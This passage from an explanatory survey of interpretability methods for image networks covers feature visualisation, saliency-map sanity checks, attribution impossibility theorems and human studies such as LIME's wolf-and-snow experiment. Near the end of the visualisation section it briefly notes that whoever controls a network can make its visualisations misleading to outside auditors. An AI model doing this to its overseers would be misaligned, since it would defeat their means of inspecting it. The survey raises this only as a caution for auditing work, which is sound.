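R(x) is the penalty and λ sets its strength. One common penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values. Another is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle.

The penalty can change the picture a great deal. Suppose a unit receives only two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is 3 times the first pixel plus the second. The search then ends at these values:

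| Quantity to maximise | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 1 | 1 |
| Activation − 2 × squared values | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The same − 0.5 × difference between the pixels | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| The same − 1 × difference between the pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rows use the same unit. Without a penalty, both pixels rise to their limit, so the image does not show that the first counts three times as much as the second. With the penalty on squared values, the pixels have a ratio of 3 to 1. The penalty on differences then reduces that ratio until the two pixels are equal.

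### Why the plain result looks like noise

In a real network, the search without a penalty usually ends in a picture that looks like coloured static. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the gradient is often largest for fine detail, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, so each step adds more speckle than shape. Networks are sensitive to such speckle even when people cannot see it, which is also why an invisible change to a photograph can make a network misclassify it.

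The static is a correct result of the search, because it does activate the unit strongly. But it is unlike anything in the training data, and an engineer can learn little from it about how the unit responds to photographs. The remedies all push the search towards images that people can recognise.

### What each remedy adds

The simplest remedy is to blur the image between steps, which removes fine detail. Another is jitter, in which the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, and often rotates and rescales it too. This also removes fine detail, because patterns that depend on exact pixel positions may work after one shift and fail after the next, while patterns that survive small movements build up. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) combined a jitter of 26 pixels with a total variation penalty and 2,000 steps. Its images for classes such as "zebra"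 were mostly easy to match with the class, and changing the strength of the penalties made little difference.

A Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves, some as broad as the picture and others only a few pixels long. The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, and rescales them so that each step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones. This brings the result closer to the mixture in natural photographs. Without the rescaling, adjusting waves would lead to the same images as adjusting pixels. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined this technique with random shifts and rotations in 2017, and the combination became a standard method. MACO, a method from 2023, fixes the strength of every wave at the level of a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up.

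Other researchers search through the images that a generative model can produce. The model has learned from many photographs to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts these numbers rather than the pixels, so even a poor result tends to look like a photograph. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object in *VITAL* that nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator.

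The central difficulty with all the remedies is that the more natural the picture looks, the more of it comes from the remedy and not from the network. Suppose a unit responds to branching shapes. A generator trained on photographs might draw a whole reindeer, with fur, hooves and snow, because antlers appeared with the rest of the animal in its training data. An engineer would conclude that the unit detects reindeer. The generator would have put back the associations that a generated image was supposed to remove.

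*Fill in the Blanks* (Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues, 2024) avoids a separate generator for this reason. It hides parts of a real image, such as a handwritten 3, and uses the classifier's gradient to fill the gaps. The results are recognisable digits, but the visible part of the real image supplies much of their structure.

### Matching the statistics of real images

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues look for an image that activates the network's earlier layers in the same pattern as a set of real images does, rather than one that maximises the activation. The real images are photographs of the class being visualised or, for a unit inside the network, the pieces of training photographs that activate the unit most.

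The comparison ignores position. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' heads, and a real photograph containing one head produces activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four places. A typical generated image may be covered in heads and produce activations of 9, 9, 8 and 7. VITAL sorts both lists, compares the largest values, then the second largest, and so on, and averages the squared differences. Here the differences are 0, 8, 8 and 7, and the average of their squares is 44.25. The program changes the image to reduce this average, which removes the extra heads but lets the remaining one appear anywhere.

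Görgün and colleagues tested whether ResNet50 would correctly classify images generated for its own classes. It assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the 2017 recipe. They also tested the images on CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs.

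These results show that VITAL's images are much more recognisable than the older ones, but not necessarily more faithful. If a network recognised reindeer only by the snow around them, photographs of reindeer would still activate its channels for antlers, and an image that matched those activations would contain antlers too. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation. Grass that often appears behind a bird then has little effect on the image for a unit that detects beaks. However, the image also depends on the rules that layer-wise relevance propagation uses to divide relevance.

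### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, guide these steps towards images that activate a chosen feature. Their method makes the compromise between natural and strongly activating images explicit:

new probability of an image ∝ its natural probability × e^(β × activation)

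The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose that 90% of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9% give it 1, and 1% give it 2. If β is 0, these shares stay the same. If β is 3, they become 13%, 27% and 60%, so most of the generated images activate the feature strongly, but weaker examples still appear. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any required average activation, this formula gives the distribution closest to that of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

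They contrast this with collecting all the photographs that activate a feature above some threshold. For a rare feature, many of those photographs lie just above the threshold, so a slightly different threshold can change which examples the engineer sees. They also avoid the written prompts that some earlier methods used to steer the diffusion model, because a feature may respond to something hard to put into words.

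The proof assumes that the natural distribution is known. In practice the diffusion model supplies it, so the details in the pictures still come partly from a second network. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion promising but warn that it can introduce artefacts of its own.

### Units with several meanings

Even a clear image can mislead if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose that a unit reaches an activation of 10 for car grilles and 9 for antlers. The search may produce a picture of grilles alone, and an engineer looking at it would have no reason to suspect that the unit also responds to antlers. If the search mixes the two, the picture may show an object that doesn't exist. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) make a related point in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*,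 which is that an image of the maximum activation leaves out any feature that produces, say, 70% of it.

An engineer can start the search several times, or add a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe a method from 2016 that produces a separate image for each type of thing a unit responds to. None of these methods guarantees that the engineer has found all the meanings.

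One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Researchers therefore now often study directions, which are weighted sums of neurons' activations. Suppose that antlers raise neurons A and B by 1 each, while car grilles raise A by 1 and lower B by 1. Neuron A responds equally to both, but the sum A + B changes by 2 for antlers and 0 for grilles, and the difference A − B changes by 0 for antlers and 2 for grilles. The program can maximise either direction as it would a single neuron. When there are more features than neurons, the directions overlap, so a direction for one feature also responds somewhat to others.

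Researchers can find a direction from labelled examples of a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) generated images for such directions, including those for "boat", "cat" and "pool table". The images showed exaggerated features of the right concepts but were sometimes hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds directions in a layer's activations without labels. It learns to reconstruct the activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of 12,288 directions for layers that represent each image patch with 384 or 768 numbers. One version of the autoencoder uses about 100 directions per patch.

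An autoencoder's training rewards good reconstruction from few directions, whether or not people can understand those directions. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, and found that the standard measures of quality mostly gave conflicting results. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single clear meaning.

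### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a generated image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting what else will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels of Inception V1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were either all generated with the 2017 recipe or all real photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

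| Experiment | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, nine images of each extreme | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, nine images of each extreme | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people, one strongly activating image only | 65% | 73% |

The generated images helped, since people in the first experiment scored close to chance without any examples. But real photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident, and when they answered correctly they did so almost four seconds faster. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference. Neither did choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret, which suggests that selectively presenting attractive examples was not a large problem.

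The test images were photographs, which may seem to give real photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is supposed to account for a unit's behaviour on natural images. They also made the task as easy as they could by testing people on photographs from the two extremes of each channel's activations, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

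Zimmermann and colleagues designed a 2021 experiment in which the supposed advantage of generated images was more likely to appear. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, covering a 90-pixel-wide square in a different place in each version. Participants had to choose which version still activated the unit more. Someone who knew, for example, that the unit responded to the eyes and not to the whole face should have done well. The 323 participants, recruited online, scored 67% with generated images as examples and 60% with no examples. With real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important part, they scored 66% to 67%. Simply choosing the version with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%.

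The first two authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The experiment was limited because the covering square could not exactly fit the important part of each photograph. Still, it provides no evidence that generated images are better than photographs at helping people distinguish what activates part of a network from what merely appears alongside it.

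Both experiments used the same network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Generated images helped less for every network. They helped more with a network trained to resist adversarial changes than with an ordinary one of the same design, but still much less than real photographs did. The newest networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

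For two of the networks, the researchers then made people's task slightly harder by using photographs from around the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Scores with real examples fell sharply, and scores with generated images fell almost to chance. People had apparently learned to recognise a unit's most extreme cases without understanding its usual behaviour.

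Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which appeared after these experiments, with 58 people. Participants rated how well a picture matched a class name and how well a picture for an inner unit matched the real images that activated it. They also described pictures in their own words. VITAL did clearly better than the other methods on all three tasks. But matching pictures to a name or a set of photographs tests plausibility, and VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such photographs. The three tests also compared VITAL only with other generated images, not with the real examples that had been more helpful in earlier studies.

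Little evidence exists so far on how well people understand learned directions. Chiaburu and colleagues tested people on two directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five real photographs, each with a four-by-four grid of scores showing how active the direction was in each cell. They wrote what they thought the direction detected, then predicted the scores for ten new photographs.

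The participants' predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true scores for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A language model using written descriptions of the cells reached 0.66 and 0.88. Most people identified the right concept but found it harder to predict how active the direction would be. The study included only 16 participants after the researchers excluded people with missing or very vague explanations, and both directions were among the most active. The results therefore give little idea of how understandable the other 12,286 directions are.

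### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether a network processes generated images in the same way as photographs. They generated images for the classes of Inception V1 and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The unit for a class therefore responds to both generated images and photographs, but apparently after largely different processing in the earlier layers.

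Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer very little about the rest of a function from its maximum. For example, the activation of the unit with two pixels was 3 times the first pixel plus the second. Another unit could have an activation equal to the first pixel plus 3 times the second. Both reach their maximum of 4 when both pixels are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their most and least activating images are identical. But if the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit has an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 1, a difference nobody could predict from those images.

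Someone who knows a unit's maximum and minimum activation can guess the value halfway between them for any image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, even after ordinary training, no way of interpreting the images that produce these two extremes can guarantee a better prediction. No such method can even be guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. A better prediction can be guaranteed only with strong knowledge of the function the unit computes, for example that it is a straight line with a single input. If the function is known to change slowly enough, one can at least use the two images to tell which end of the range the unit's activation for a new image will be closer to.

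This result concerns guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still often work. The participants who scored 82% evidently learned something from the images. But their task involved extreme activations, and accuracy fell almost to chance on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if the images showed little beyond what produces the maximum activation.

The proof also assumes that the engineer has only the two extreme images and their activations. Penalties can add information. With the penalty on squared values, the first two-pixel unit gives 0.75 and 0.25 and the second gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the engineer can tell them apart. This works because both units are linear, but units deep inside a network are usually nonlinear.

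Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward, either building networks with a simpler structure or abandoning activation maximisation. VITAL and the diffusion method partly abandon it, since they describe typical images rather than a single maximum. VITAL might well do better on the test of similarity between layers, but a good result would be less informative than for another method, because VITAL explicitly matches activations in some of those layers.

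Someone who controls a network can also make its generated images misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these images. They recommend that engineers examining their own networks use the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. For example, if a generated image suggests that a unit detects antlers, the engineer can measure the unit's activation on photographs of reindeer with and without antlers, and on photographs of bare branches.

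## Whether a map is faithful to the model

Engineers can treat a saliency map as a hypothesis too. A map that highlights a reindeer's antlers suggests that the network relies on them, which may be false. Deletion tests and ROAR check such hypotheses by changing the photographs, but engineers can also change the network. If they randomize its weights and the map stays the same, the map probably did not reflect anything the network had learned.

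### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a weight test and a label test. In the weight test, an engineer makes a map with the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. The engineer repeats this, randomising one more layer each time and working back towards the input, until nothing the network learned is left.

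In the label test, the engineer shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a second network of the same design on them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A large network can memorise shuffled labels. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained this way classified more than 95% of the training images as labelled but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

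Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are partly made from them, hardly changed either. Both kinds of map also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

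The gradient map of a network with a single convolutional layer can show an object's edges even when the weights are random. If the layer's filter is 3 pixels square, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a patch of plain sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at the border between sky and antler, and so does the gradient. The antler's outline therefore appears in the map although the network has learned nothing about antlers. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

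The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps also still ranked the pixels in a similar order when the attributions were compared without their signs. With the signs included, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

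Both methods multiply something by the pixel values, which preserves the shape of the bird. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and their gradients in the trained network are 2, −1 and 3. Gradient times input gives attributions of 0, −0.1 and 2.7. With random gradients of −1, 2 and −2, the attributions become 0, 0.2 and −1.8. If the map shows only absolute values, the third pixel is still the brightest and the first is still black, although every gradient has changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

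### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two similar maps may both be faithful. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a faithful map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network might well highlight it too. The similarity could then be due to the pictures rather than the saliency method.

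They therefore invented tasks in which the maps for two networks ought to differ. For one task, they put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two lists of classes. The network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random network. It also passed when they added a shape to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit.

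Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. That doesn't make the method safe to use on an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, where a viewer can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. They conclude that the weight test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

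Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test favours noise. One common measure of similarity between pictures depends on whether their pixels vary together. Two pictures of random speckle therefore score close to zero, and a saliency method that produced only speckle would pass with the best possible result. Plain gradient maps are speckled, which may partly explain why they do so well.

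They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes survive randomisation. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the layers above can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map must leave it dark before and after the engineer randomises the upper layers. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG network and randomised the rest. In their layer-wise relevance propagation maps, the lake and the grass remained unimportant, while a flagstick and a golf ball still stood out.

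Some networks have connections that carry signals around a layer. In ResNet-34, one such network, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores. The network's output had not changed much, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

When Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the weight test. The result does not fully remove the doubt about guided backpropagation. Blurring an object's outline may lower the score in almost any competent network, so a map of edges could do well without containing much information about the particular network.

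Both groups of critics accept that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. An engineer can use them to reject a method whose maps should have changed and did not, but a large change alone does not show that a method is good. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and treats a larger change in the map as stronger dependence on the learned weights, although pure speckle would also get the top score on that scale.

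### Recent results

The weight test still reveals problems in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, by randomising the last three layers of a VGG network. This barely changed how the maps ranked the pixels (the rank correlation was about 1.00). The paper traces this to a part of the calculation that uses only non-negative weights, where the gradients grow so large that the last layers make almost no difference.

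*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer with built-in explanations. The contributions it assigns to parts of the image, and to pairs of parts, add up to the class score with an error of at most 0.000015. Replacing the class prototypes (learned patterns that stand for each class) with random ones reduced the correlation from 1 to 0 and accuracy on bird photographs from 92% to 1.5%. This is close to what the design guarantees, since the contributions are the terms that make up the score.

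Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, tested relatives of Grad-CAM on a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. They randomised the classifier head, the final part that turns the network's features into class scores, and then continued into the convolutional layers. These are the average rank correlations with the original maps for 60 scans, ignoring the sign:

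| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head only | 0.330 | 0.265 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Everything down to a middle block | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.553 | 0.539 |
| Everything down to a shallow block | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.575 | 0.387 |

With a random head, the network could no longer classify anything, yet the Eigen-CAM maps were identical and the LayerCAM maps nearly identical to those from before. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in a convolutional layer's activations and does not use the class score, so changes to the head cannot affect its maps. An Eigen-CAM map therefore cannot explain why the network chose one type of tumour over another.

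Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare both methods to edge detectors, whose output depends on the image and not on what a network has learned. This comparison is doubtful because the correlations they report fell well below 1 once they randomised the convolutional layers. The maps seem to depend on features the network has learned, but hardly at all on how it uses them to decide.

LayerCAM was the best of the existing methods at pointing to tumours. The brightest point on its maps fell inside the tumour in 12.3% of scans with pituitary tumours, compared with 1.3% for Grad-CAM. A doctor comparing the maps with the scans would have preferred LayerCAM, even though its maps were almost the same when the network's decisions were random.

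### An impossibility theorem

Even a map that depends on the network in the right way may not answer the question an engineer wants to ask. Suppose that an X-ray carries a watermark with a brightness of 1, and the engineer wants to know what the network would do if the brightness were anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. The theorem has four premises:

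- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baselines).
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does near the input, the class includes models that do the same there and follow almost any bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
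- The baseline reaches beyond the range the engineer is asking about, as a black image normally does.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and RISE are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but that does not guarantee that their maps are faithful.

Now suppose that the engineer adopts some rule for raising an alarm about the watermark, using only its attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the network does respond to the watermark, and its specificity is the probability of no alarm when it does not. Both are worst-case figures, so they have to hold for every network of that kind in the class. The theorem states that

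specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to catch at least 90% of the cases in which the network responds to the watermark, its guaranteed rate of clearing a network that ignores the watermark is at most 10%. An engineer could do equally well without looking at the map by raising the alarm at random 90% of the time.

Very simple models are enough to show why. Let x be the brightness of the watermark, with a baseline of 0, and consider three models:

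| Brightness x | Rising: x | Flat: min(2x, 1) | Falling: min(3x, 2 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 (actual value) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

All three outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in each case. But making the watermark slightly brighter raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Any rule that uses only the attribution therefore gives the same result for all three models. The OR and AND models had the same Shapley values for a similar reason.

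Adding more inputs doesn't help. If the output depends only on the watermark, linearity requires the method to give the watermark the same attribution it would get as the only input, and completeness fixes that at 1. The other two premises are also necessary here. If the class contained only straight lines, the engineer could work out the slope from an attribution of 1. If the baseline were 0.95, inside the range in question, the attributions would be 0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the engineer could tell the models apart.

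An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret. The function 2 × |x − 0.5| equals 1 at both the baseline and the actual value, so the watermark gets an attribution of zero, although the output rises steeply with brightness around x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the Shapley values, though it may still be correct.

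### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a class, and a rule with no such guarantee might still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to rare cases. They first consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, a family too simple for the theorem to apply, and draw the coefficient a from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is the opposite of the slope's sign more than a quarter of the time.

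They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of tables (such as credit applications) and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attribution could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

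SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, perhaps because those networks were simple. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten per image. A single pixel seldom matters much to a classifier, and engineers usually look at whole regions, so the results are weak evidence about whether a map can help an engineer find a large watermark.

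The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when changes to the input are very small. The gradient's values for the three models in the table are 1, 0 and −1, which is the information the engineer needed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any model with a gradient at the input, there is a range of changes small enough that sensitivity can be read perfectly from the gradient. Complete and linear methods can still fail in that range, because their attributions also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input. However, the range may be much too small to be useful, and on images the gradient did no better than the other methods even for changes of a few per cent.

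An engineer can avoid the problem by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a procedure that makes random changes to the input and reports an effect if any of them moves the output by more than a chosen amount. It never reports an effect that doesn't exist, though it can miss one. If the output can change by no more than the input does, and a change of up to 5% in one pixel can move the output by 1%, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this effect in five runs. For a watermark of ten pixels, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

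These figures are for a search that assumes almost nothing about the network. A narrower question may need far fewer runs. To find out whether a watermark affects the network's output for one X-ray, the engineer can compare the outputs with and without it, although the result still depends on what replaces the watermark. The engineer has to choose the question first, and a saliency map can help by suggesting where to look.

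### When maps disagree

Different methods often give different maps for the same network because they measure different things, but a person who sees only one map will usually take it as the explanation.

Different networks can also give different maps for the same image. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six types of network to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images, with ten versions of each type trained from different random starts. Within each type, the Grad-CAM maps were very similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, partly because all ten versions shared the same pretrained layers and differed only in a small part added on top.

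Grad-CAM maps from different types of network were only weakly to moderately similar, even when the networks predicted people's ratings equally well. Maps made by masking pixels showed almost no similarity, except between two closely related VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35.

Some of these differences were probably real differences between the networks. People tended to find high-quality images authentic, and the VGG networks appear to have predicted authenticity almost entirely from quality. Once the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other types of network). Yet the VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, at 0.99, so stability was not a reliable sign that the maps showed what makes an image look authentic.

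Re Depaolini and Hasson then averaged the predictions of all 60 networks, which was more accurate than using any single type. Masking maps for this combined model took several hours per image, so they tried LIME as a quicker substitute. Its maps correlated only moderately with the masking maps, at about 0.5 to 0.6. They conclude that an accurate model of people's judgements is weak evidence about which cues people use. Showing which cues people use requires more than faithfulness, because a map could describe its own network perfectly and still reveal nothing about people.

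Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreement between models is unavoidable when features are correlated. In that case, no ranking of features by their overall importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts the feature that the model uses more above the one it uses less, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in which attributions add up.

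The proof is short. Antlers and muzzles nearly always appear together, so networks trained from different random starts may learn to use them differently. Suppose one network relies more on the antlers and another more on the muzzle. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say the antlers. A stable ranking must then put the antlers first for the second network too, even though that network relies more on the muzzle. The proof does not depend on how a feature's importance is calculated, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a proof-checking language.

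A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. When two features are interchangeable, each can be equally likely to rank higher after retraining. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions over about 25 retrained models, which makes reversals rare but reports interchangeable features as tied. The average shows what this kind of training tends to produce. An engineer investigating why one deployed network made a mistake still needs an explanation of that network, and the theorem does not rule out a faithful one.

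A saliency map can change while the prediction does not, even with the same method and the same network, as Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) note in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*.

### Cleaner maps and higher ratings

A plausible map is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful maps look plausible more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose a method produces a neat outline of the animal for 90% of photographs when the network relies on the animal, and also for 90% when it relies on the snow in the background. Seeing the outline then doesn't change the probability that the network relies on the animal. Guided backpropagation comes close to this on ordinary photographs, since it produces much the same outline for a trained network as for one with random weights.

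Researchers can also make maps more plausible by changing the network. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to make it fail. This tends to concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels. They then added a step that blurs the network's activations, which made the maps more coherent.

They showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps were for 20 images of clothing, animals and vehicles, and each student saw a map from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one with the blurring step as well. The students did not know which was which. They rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification. The other figures below are for the two image collections from which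 the 20 images came:

| Measure | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | With blurring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness score, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness score, animals and vehicles | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
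| Accuracy, animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Trust rose by more than half, while the faithfulness scores barely improved. The scores come from ROAD, which tends to favour blurred maps, so even the small gains may come from the maps' smoother appearance. Students commented that the smoothed maps matched the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

The students trusted the retrained networks' classifications more, although on unaltered images those networks made about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones. The retrained networks misclassified deliberately altered images far less often, but the students had no information about that.

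## What engineers have found with these pictures

The students who rated those maps could not test the networks. An engineer who sees an unexpected bright patch can edit that part of the image and run the network again to see whether its output changes. Researchers have found many spurious features this way. In one of the best-known cases, however, the researchers planted the fault themselves to see whether other people would notice it.

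### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

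| Answer | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably made the snow easier to notice. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment does not show whether they would have kept trusting a good one. And they already knew what a spurious feature was, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues recruited them.

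### A tag on the horse pictures

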